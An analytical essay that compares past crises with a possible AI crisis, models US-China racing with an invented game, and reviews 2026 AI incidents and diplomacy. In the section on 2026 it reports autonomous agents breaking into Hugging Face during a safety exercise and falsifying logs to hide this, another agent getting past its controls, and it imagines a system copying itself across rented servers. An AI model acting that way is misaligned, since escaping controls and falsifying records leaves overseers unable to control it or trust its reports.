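The hotline was the most direct result of the Cuban missile crisis. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Radio Moscow to save time. The crisis had less influence on the test ban, because negotiators had been working on one since 1958. They left out underground tests because Moscow would accept only two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. The crisis had even less influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly had already called for such a treaty in 1961, and China's first test in 1964 gave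 both superpowers another reason to want one.

The United States and the Soviet Union both remained superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles by about 1970. Some historians attribute this build-up to the Soviet humiliation over Cuba, and others to programmes that Moscow had begun before the crisis.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The Soviet Union was still a superpower when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but its economy was stagnating and it was fighting a war in Afghanistan. The government said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

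Governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires countries to warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can request and give help. The agency had issued guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the negotiators had a text to start from. The negotiators left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

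The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States as the only superpower. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the collapse, even more than his own reforms. The historian Serhii Plokhy has shown how anger over the accident and the cover-up fed the Ukrainian independence movement, and more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters backed independence in December 1991.

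The claim does badly on Drezner's test because many other things were also weakening the Soviet Union. World oil prices fell by about half in 1986, which cut the country's main source of foreign currency. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister of Russia, considered this a central cause of the collapse. Gorbachev's reforms also let long-suppressed national movements organise. Lithuania, where the main grievance was the Soviet annexation of 1940, declared independence before Ukraine did. Gorbachev also had an obvious interest in an explanation that put less blame on his own policies. The accident may have hastened the collapse, but there is little reason to think the Soviet Union would have survived without it.

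### The financial crisis of 2008

In 2007 the United States was the dominant power, and China's economy was about a quarter the size of America's at market exchange rates. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and the panic spread to banks around the world.

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008. In London the following April they promised $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, and in September 2009 they made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation. The group's finance ministers had met since 1999, so the crisis gave an existing body a larger role. China also launched a very large stimulus. Harder reforms took longer. One that raised China's share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from about 4 to 6 percent took effect only in January 2016.

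The 2008 financial crisis explains at most about a third of China's gain on the United States between 2007 and 2012, though many people saw it as the moment when power moved east. China's economy grew from 12 percent of America's in 2000 to 25 percent in 2007 and 52 percent in 2012. At the pace set before the crisis, it would have reached about 42 percent in 2012 anyway, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise after 2007. The Chinese currency also gained value in those years, so the crisis may explain less than the remaining third. If we count only these two countries and measure power by output, the effective number of powers rose from 1.5 in 2007 to 1.8 in 2012, compared with 1.7 on the earlier trend.

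The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States and discredited American regulators, as an accident at an American AI laboratory might. Yet frightened investors bought dollars, and foreign central banks borrowed them from the Federal Reserve, the only institution that could create them. A crisis can therefore damage a country's reputation while other countries still depend on it for help.

### COVID-19

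According to Drezner, the world was moving slowly towards bipolarity before the pandemic, and China and the United States were both becoming more closed. The World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020.

Governments mostly looked after themselves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Drezner cites a count of 157 export controls on medical goods in 86 jurisdictions within the first few months. When Australia asked for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus, China put stiff tariffs on Australian barley. President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal, Trump ordered it again on his return to office, and it took effect in January 2026. Vaccines arrived within a year, but Burrows and Agachi report in *Welcome to 2030* that less than 12 percent of people in Africa had received a dose by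 December 2021.

WHO members decided that month to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States, but left its hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

In a poll of international relations scholars in May 2020, 54 percent disagreed that the pandemic would fundamentally alter the distribution of power, and 31 percent agreed. The majority looks right so far. China's economy fell from about three quarters of the size of America's in 2021 to under two thirds in 2024, but a property slump in China and a strong dollar explain much of that decline. There is even less sign of an effect on trade. China supplied about 18 percent of American goods imports in both 2019 and 2021. Its share fell sharply before and after the pandemic's worst years, and American tariffs are a more likely cause than the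 pandemic.

Drezner allowed that the pandemic could lead to a new order indirectly, if it cost Trump the 2020 election and so removed the leader who was doing most to change the old one. Trump lost that election but won in 2024, so any such effect lasted four years.

### Grading the scenarios of 2020

The pandemic also allows a test of crisis scenarios that forecasters wrote during the shock. *What World Post-COVID-19?* (Burrows and Engelke, 2020), written for the Atlantic Council, presents three. The latest date in these scenarios is the mid-2020s, so late 2026 is a fair time to grade them.

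In "Great Accelerator Downwards", recovery is slow and rivalry grows. In "China First", China gains at the West's expense. In "New Renaissance", the major economies cooperate and recover together.

| Scenario | Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Accelerator Downwards | A vaccine takes much longer than hoped | Vaccination began in December 2020 | Wrong |
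| | US tariffs on China continue | Biden kept them and Trump raised them | Right |
| | The EU gives grants to hard-hit members | It agreed a recovery fund in July 2020 | Right |
| | Washington builds a firewall against China and Russia | No general firewall exists | Wrong |
| | Growth is slow everywhere by the mid-2020s | The US economy grew by almost 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024 | Wrong |
| China First | A re-elected Trump accepts a wealth tax | He lost in 2020 and has never accepted one | Wrong |
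| | Russia and China strengthen their ties | They did, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine | Right |
| | The US and Europe draw closer | They did until 2024, then quarrelled over tariffs, Ukraine and Greenland | Half right |
| | US allies in Asia reject a NATO-like alliance and sign trade deals with Beijing | Japan, South Korea and Australia signed a trade pact with China in November 2020, and no Asian NATO exists | Right |
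| | Power tilts towards China | China's economy shrank relative to America's after 2021 | Wrong on output |
| New Renaissance | Trump loses in 2020 | He did, though he returned in 2025 | Right |
| | A vaccine brings a rapid recovery | It did, mainly in rich countries | Mostly right |
| | The G20 has everyone vaccinated free of charge | Most Africans were still waiting at the end of 2021 | Wrong |
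| | Governments create a global agency to warn of disease, conflict and climate dangers | None exists | Wrong |
| | The US, the EU and China consider a joint "Marshall Plan" for poor countries | Nothing of the kind is under way | Wrong |

Six of the fifteen predictions came true or nearly true, and no scenario did much better than the others, though a different selection of predictions would give a different score. The successes included tariffs, closer ties between Russia and China, and Asian allies trading with Beijing while relying on Washington, all of which were in place before the virus. Five of the eight failed predictions required governments to do something new. This pattern fits Haass's argument, although he was wrong about Europe. He expected power to shift from Brussels to national capitals, but the EU borrowed jointly on a scale it had never tried.

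In "New Renaissance", Burrows and Engelke expected a change of president and a rapid vaccine to lead to cooperation. Both happened, but the cooperation did not follow. An AI crisis could also fail to produce cooperation if engineers found a reliable fix within months and governments saw no further need for common rules.

None of the three scenarios includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or the boom in AI, which have probably affected world politics more since 2022 than the pandemic has. The scenarios' broad outcomes had also appeared before the pandemic, in a report by Burrows for the Atlantic Council that described multipolarity with limited cooperation as the best case and a hostile new bipolarity as the worst.

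The scenarios that do name 2030 came later, in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2022* (2022). They have four years left, and the early results are mixed. "Cold War II" correctly anticipated US restrictions on chip exports to China and further Russian gains in eastern Ukraine. It also included US recognition of Taiwan in 2025 and China's seizure of the Pratas Islands in response, neither of which happened. In "A Democratic Renaissance", a Chinese slowdown leads Beijing to adopt market reforms. China's economy has slowed, but Beijing has not adopted the reforms. Burrows and Agachi's accompanying forecast, that China would probably become the largest economy late this decade or early in the next, now looks too early.

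### What the four shocks changed

| Crisis | Leading powers before and after | Time to the first new agreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Two, then two | 8 months (hotline) | Only the rules |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two, then one from 1991 | 5 months (conventions) | The rules, and perhaps the timing of the Soviet collapse |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | One and a rising China, then the same with China closer | 2 months (G20 summit) | The rules, and the speed of China's rise |
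| COVID-19 | The US ahead of China, then the same | Over 4 years (amended health regulations, June 2024) | Almost nothing |

None of the four shocks clearly changed the number of powers by itself. This fits Gilpin's and Ikenberry's arguments, since none of the shocks was a great war. But four well-known cases can't show how often crises change the balance of power, and the deadliest AI crises could do more damage than any of these four.

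The quick agreements required only a communications link, a duty to report accidents or a summit. Governments took years to agree to anything that gave foreigners access or votes, or they left it out, as they did with inspections for underground nuclear tests. An agreed halt to frontier AI would need inspectors in data centres, so these cases suggest that governments would be unlikely to agree to one quickly. An AI hotline needs far less, and Washington announced an AI-incident channel with Beijing in September 2026 without waiting for an AI crisis.

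The cases also fit the argument that a disputed cause is especially harmful. Photographs showed who had put missiles in Cuba, and no one disputed which reactor had exploded. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and the pandemic led to the slowest agreement. But relations between Washington and Beijing were already poor in 2020, so the dispute may explain only part of the delay.

### Where the analogies break down

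Private companies build most frontier AI, so in this respect the 2008 financial crisis is a closer match than the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the missiles they bargained over. One day after Lehman failed, the US government agreed to take almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG. This supports the first step of the two-bloc argument, that a frightened government can take charge of a company very quickly. But the government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012. If government control of AI companies lapsed in the same way, a bloc built on that control might not last.

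Private ownership of AI laboratories makes a halt harder to promise, because a president would be making the promise for laboratories that the government doesn't run. But it could make weaker common rules easier to agree on. In 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association to review the safety of each other's plants. AI companies could do something similar while their governments were still arguing, which would help keep some common rules in a world with two or more major powers.

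Because AI models can be copied, a halt is harder to enforce and one state's dominance is harder to keep. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, whereas nuclear bomb material is very hard to make, which is partly why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up. Fragmentation becomes more likely if criminals get the weights, and several centres of power become more likely if capable governments do. But copied weights may not be enough to spread power widely. Scientists around the world could study the new vaccines, but few countries had the factories to make them. If chips limit AI in the same way, most countries would still depend on the United States or China after a leak, and two blocs would remain likely.

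The Cuban missile crisis ended within two weeks, and central banks could calm the panic of 2008 by lending. COVID-19 kept returning in new variants, and governments kept closing their borders. An AI system that kept copying itself between rented servers would be more like COVID-19 than the missile crisis. Lasting harm would give governments more reason to cut links, making fragmentation more likely. It would also make two blocs more likely, because countries that needed new repairs every month would have more reason to stay with a protector. And it could keep leaders frightened long enough to negotiate the inspections that a halt requires, although the system would have spread to many more machines by then.

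The closest precedent for a single dominant power emerging is 1991, when the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States as the only superpower. An AI crisis could bring down a state that was already failing, as Chernobyl may have done to the Soviet Union, but neither the United States nor China is failing now.

AI itself might produce dominance in a way that none of these shocks could. Drezner thought that the first country with an easily reproducible vaccine would show a new kind of power. American and European companies won that race, but their countries gained no visible lasting advantage, partly because a vaccine doesn't help its inventor make the next one much faster. An AI system might help its developer build the next one much faster. In Gilpin's theory, new powers arise from uneven growth, so if a crisis denied some countries advanced AI for ten years while others kept using it,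 the difference in access could change the balance of power more than the damage from the crisis itself.

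## Would Washington and Beijing cooperate after a crisis?

Only Washington and Beijing, acting together, could keep most of the world from getting advanced AI for ten years. If they agreed on limits and enforced them on everyone else, the result would be managed bipolarity. Without an agreement, the outcome would depend on how much control each had over other countries. Two hostile blocs would form if each kept its allies in line, and the order would fragment if other countries stopped following either of them.

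### When racing stops paying

A small game with invented payoffs shows how much the two governments would have to fear a disaster before they cooperated. Each chooses whether to race for more capable AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2. Each government that races also risks a disaster that would harm both, which lowers both expected scores by d. For example, a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would take 20 points from each side gives a d of 1.

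| US score, Chinese score | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1 − d, 4 − d |
| US races | 4 − d, 1 − d | 2 − 2d, 2 − 2d |

If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 4 − d by racing and 3 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 2 − 2d by racing and 1 − d by holding back. In both cases, racing gives Washington 1 − d more than holding back, so racing is better when d is below 1 and holding back is better when d is above 1. The same is true for Beijing.

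When d is 0.5, both governments race and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. When d is 1.5, both hold back even without a treaty. A disaster could therefore lead two governments that distrust each other to hold back, if it raised both governments' estimates of d above 1.

This creates a difficulty for Frelinger and Mueller, who want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The resilience they recommend would lower d. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, both governments race as before, and each scores 1.2 instead of 0.4. But if d falls from 1.5 to 0.75, racing becomes worthwhile again, and each side's score drops from 3 to 0.5. The strategy is a good bet if the governments would have raced anyway, which seems a safe assumption in 2026.

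### "This could only happen to them"

The calculation changes if each government thinks its rival's programme is much more dangerous than its own. Suppose an American laboratory loses control of a system, and Beijing now puts the expected loss from the American programme at 10 but still puts the loss from its own at 0.5. If the United States keeps racing, Beijing scores 2 − 10 − 0.5 = −8.5 by racing and 1 − 10 = −9 by holding back, so it races. The loss of 10 is the same in both cases, so Beijing would hold back only if it saw enough danger in its own programme.

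The same accident can therefore have three different results:

| What the governments conclude | Danger the US sees in its own programme | Danger China sees in its own programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory could have done this | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both hold back |
| Washington blames its own methods, and Beijing blames American carelessness | 1.5 | 0.5 | Only the US holds back |
| Washington blames Chinese sabotage, and Beijing blames American carelessness | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both race |

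After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments could each see that their own missiles might have started a war. Western reactor operators, by contrast, could point out after Chernobyl that they didn't use the Soviet design.

Governments that blame each other can still want a deal. In the example, Beijing would score 3 if both sides held back, compared with −8.5 if both raced, so it would want the Americans to stop. But once they had stopped, Beijing could score 3.5 by racing in secret. Washington would know this and demand inspections. After a crisis that each blamed on the other, both governments might therefore want a treaty badly but have very little trust that either side would keep it. If they still disagreed about the cause, they might not agree on what the inspectors should look for.

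### What makes the race harder to stop

Root models the United States and China as the only players in a series of games. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from mutual cooperation, which produces the most economic growth, but each does better by competing, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, the two governments sabotage each other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents sabotage as a threat that deters states from seeking dominance. In Root's first game, both governments adopt sabotage as policy and lose growth as a result. If the game is closer to the truth, a real accident would happen among many acts of sabotage, and officials would find it much harder to believe that it was an accident.

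Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

The invented game shows how much a decisive weapon could matter. Suppose the side that races alone gets such a weapon and scores 14 instead of 4, while the side that holds back scores −9 instead of 1. Racing then remains the better choice until d reaches 11, so a disaster would have to look eleven times as bad before either government held back.

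The result for repeated play is more surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation. With the original payoffs and a d of 0.5, a government that breaks an agreement gains 0.5 in the first round. If its rival then races in every later round, it loses 2 each time. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as each government values the next round at least 20 percent as much as the current one. But this assumes that the next round has the same terms. If cheating could bring a breakthrough that settles the contest, the threat of later punishment is much weaker, which may help explain Root's result.

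Root's final extension adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for Washington and Beijing to cooperate on nonproliferation. Such cooperation resembles managed bipolarity more than a halt, since two governments can keep a technology from everyone else while continuing to develop it themselves.

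### How much the stakes depend on belief

The five papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned in 2025 disagree about how high the stakes are. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI won't let one nuclear power disarm another, because an attacker couldn't test such a complicated strike in the real world. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect critical systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

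If Fearon is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and the payoffs are closer to 4 and 1 than to 14 and −9. A smaller disaster would then make restraint worthwhile. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups that use AGI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to turn a society against itself. They would be a common enemy for Washington and Beijing, and in Root's last model this kind of risk leads to cooperation.

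Karl Mueller's paper in the collection explains why an attack could happen even if Fearon is right. Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a president who wrongly thinks China is about to get a disarming weapon may attack first. Mueller describes three ways to avert such an attack: protect AI facilities so that it would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer something that makes peace more attractive, such as transparency or shared technology. The threat of retaliation is the weakest of the three against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

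A reward for holding back can also change the result of the invented game. If d is 0.5, restraint becomes the better choice when the reward is worth more than 0.5 and only a government that holds back can get it. Access to advanced chips might be worth that much to Beijing, but Washington would have to be willing to offer it, and in 2026 it was moving in the opposite direction.

The papers also differ on how fast AI should be developed. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when neither side knows how advanced the other's AI is, so she thinks faster and more open development could make the rivalry safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. After a crisis, Kreps's argument would depend on whether the two governments were still willing to be open. Frightened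 governments usually classify more, which would prolong the uncertainty that worries her.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI are closely linked and often identical, so inspectors checking one would need access to the other. A government that agreed to this would expose military and commercial secrets. Nuclear facilities are easier to inspect because they are visible and serve few other purposes.

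Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" instead of negotiating a treaty for everyone. Its members would enforce standards that distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as verifiable watermarks, different hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have reasons to join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help cover compliance costs or shut other suppliers out of their markets.

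Marking military systems could make a crisis less dangerous. Suppose an American AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese port. If the members of the cartel have marked all their military systems and this agent has no mark, Washington can offer that as some evidence that it didn't order an attack. But Beijing would have to believe that the American armed forces never use unmarked agents and that the agent hadn't changed its own records.

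A cartel would also affect the distribution of power, because its members would write standards that everyone else had to meet. This points towards managed bipolarity, with a few companies as junior partners. India or Brazil could reasonably see the cartel as a way to keep them out. If one of them backed a developer that ignored the standards and published its models, the members would have to punish that country or let the cartel weaken.

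According to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, experts at an October 2025 conference recommended a more modest start, beginning where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophe and making systems reliable. The experts also wanted negotiators to specify the kind of AI and the application they meant to govern, because they thought rules for all AI would be too general.

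### The alarms of 2026

Three episodes in 2026 provide some small-scale evidence. The first, in which nobody was harmed, was the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back because of its skill at finding security flaws.

The second episode did involve a break-in. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened in July during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. In the third episode, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

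All three systems came from American companies. Hugging Face is also American, and Australia is a US ally, so none of the episodes gave Washington and Beijing a reason to accuse each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder case. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, LaRoche writes, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

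The falsified logs make this problem worse. A government that wanted to prove its innocence would probably offer the company's records as evidence, and its rival would have good reason to distrust them.

### What the companies and governments did

The companies responded first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after another agent got past its controls, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only with additional safeguards. OpenAI paused without a promise from Chinese developers to do the same.

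The game predicts this response from a developer that sees the danger in its own programme. OpenAI couldn't assume that only someone else's agents would do such a thing. However, the company also faced investigations and bad publicity, so fear of another accident may not have been its only reason for pausing. A leading company also gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than by halting for several years.

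On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. It brings their practices somewhat closer together but doesn't include Chinese or European companies.

Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and to fine those that break the rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU adopted the law behind these powers in 2024, so they are not a response to the events of 2026. They also widen the difference between Europe's binding rules and the voluntary promises that companies have signed in the United States.

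### A channel with no agreed purpose

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

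The two governments announced the channel on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which are almost identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

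Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might be used every month under Triolo's standard but go unused for years under Chan's.

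Triolo also points out that both governments would need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. A president can't warn Beijing about an escape that a company has kept secret. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other, and probably assign technical staff to handle those reports.

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the rules to cover which events governments must report, how quickly, what information they share and what happens if they don't comply. It argues that without a record of reported cases, nobody could learn how the risks develop. Detailed reports might also encourage restraint. If Chinese engineers read how an American AI agent escaped, they might recognise the same weakness in their own systems, and Beijing would then see more danger in its own programme.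 A notice saying only that something had gone wrong in California would not have this effect, but a detailed account might reveal trade or military secrets.

According to the same account, China should participate fully in the talks and more countries should be heard. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Washington may accept rules shared with one rival more readily than rules that a hundred countries help write.

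### Shenzhen and the second round

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

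The formal dialogue has a separate schedule, and the Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments set the second round for 27 November. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that they go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a requirement would be the first shared rule to affect what companies can sell.

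The most concrete result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

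Requiring a human to make the decision may also achieve little. Henry and Shattuck warn that an officer overloaded with a model's recommendations can end up approving them without real scrutiny. A commander who has ten minutes to review forty targets from an AI system technically makes each decision, but has an average of only 15 seconds for it. The pledge would mean more if it set a minimum review time or named the decisions that no machine may prepare.

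Bessent also came very close that day to saying "this could only happen to them". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these". But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. He concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that reasons this way responds to more attacks by speeding up its own AI development.

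Trump's view of the stakes makes restraint harder too. He told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," which resembles the version of the game with payoffs of 14 and −9. He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These statements are compatible if the rules impose little burden, but not if they would make America lose its lead.

### Chips on the other side of the ledger

New US chip controls took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

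China threatened countermeasures and could restrict rare earths again, though an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks this would destroy the trade truce. The article also reports that the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

| Event in 2026 | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on common rules |
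|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Little, unless they last | None |
| White House accord | Little | Weak standards for six American companies |
| European Commission's powers | Little so far | Binding in the EU, but further from American practice |
| US-China dialogue and channel | None | A first step towards reporting incidents |
| Military AI pledge | None | A shared principle without a text |
| November chip rule | Towards concentration | Washington and Beijing move further apart |

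Most experts in the CFR survey expected a serious accident to concentrate capability and make rules more coherent. The responses to the 2026 incidents slightly support the prediction about rules and offer almost no support for the one about capability. The one measure that clearly concentrates capability came from the rivalry with China, and it would probably have happened even if OpenAI's agents had never left their test environment.

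The chip rule also shows how hostile blocs could form even while the two leaders get along. Brazil and Indonesia took no part in the talks in Shenzhen, yet their data centre operators now need Washington's permission to buy the best chips. The two countries might accept American conditions, turn to Chinese chips or look for partners of their own.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks the American lead helps because it makes Trump confident enough to approve talks. But he calls a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

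### From small incidents to a large one

The governments' limited response to small incidents is weak evidence of how they would respond to a disaster, because restraint can start abruptly as fear grows. In the invented game, both governments still race after an incident raises d from 0.1 to 0.4, but both hold back after a disaster raises it to 1.5.

The modest cooperation of 2026 could equally make cooperation in a crisis look more likely than it is. Washington and Beijing had about ten weeks between the Hugging Face breach and the September agreement, and neither had to explain a death to its public. In the port disaster, they might have hours. The channel requires little of them now, but in an emergency an official would have to decide whether to reveal a secret system's weakness to a rival who might exploit it.

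The incidents also took place during an unusually warm period between the two leaders. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi their countries would stay out of trouble while the two men were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. By 2030, their personal relationship would have ended, and an AI crisis would test whatever rules and working contacts remained.

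Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". That is plausible for accidents with clear victims and causes, but if one side mistakes an error for an attack, it could retaliate before anyone reconsiders.

A medium-sized incident between the two countries would be better evidence of whether they would cooperate than anything that happened in 2026. Suppose an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network and delayed operations for a day. It would matter a great deal whether Washington reported the breach before Beijing discovered it, whether Beijing believed the explanation, and whether Chinese developers then checked their own agents for the same fault.
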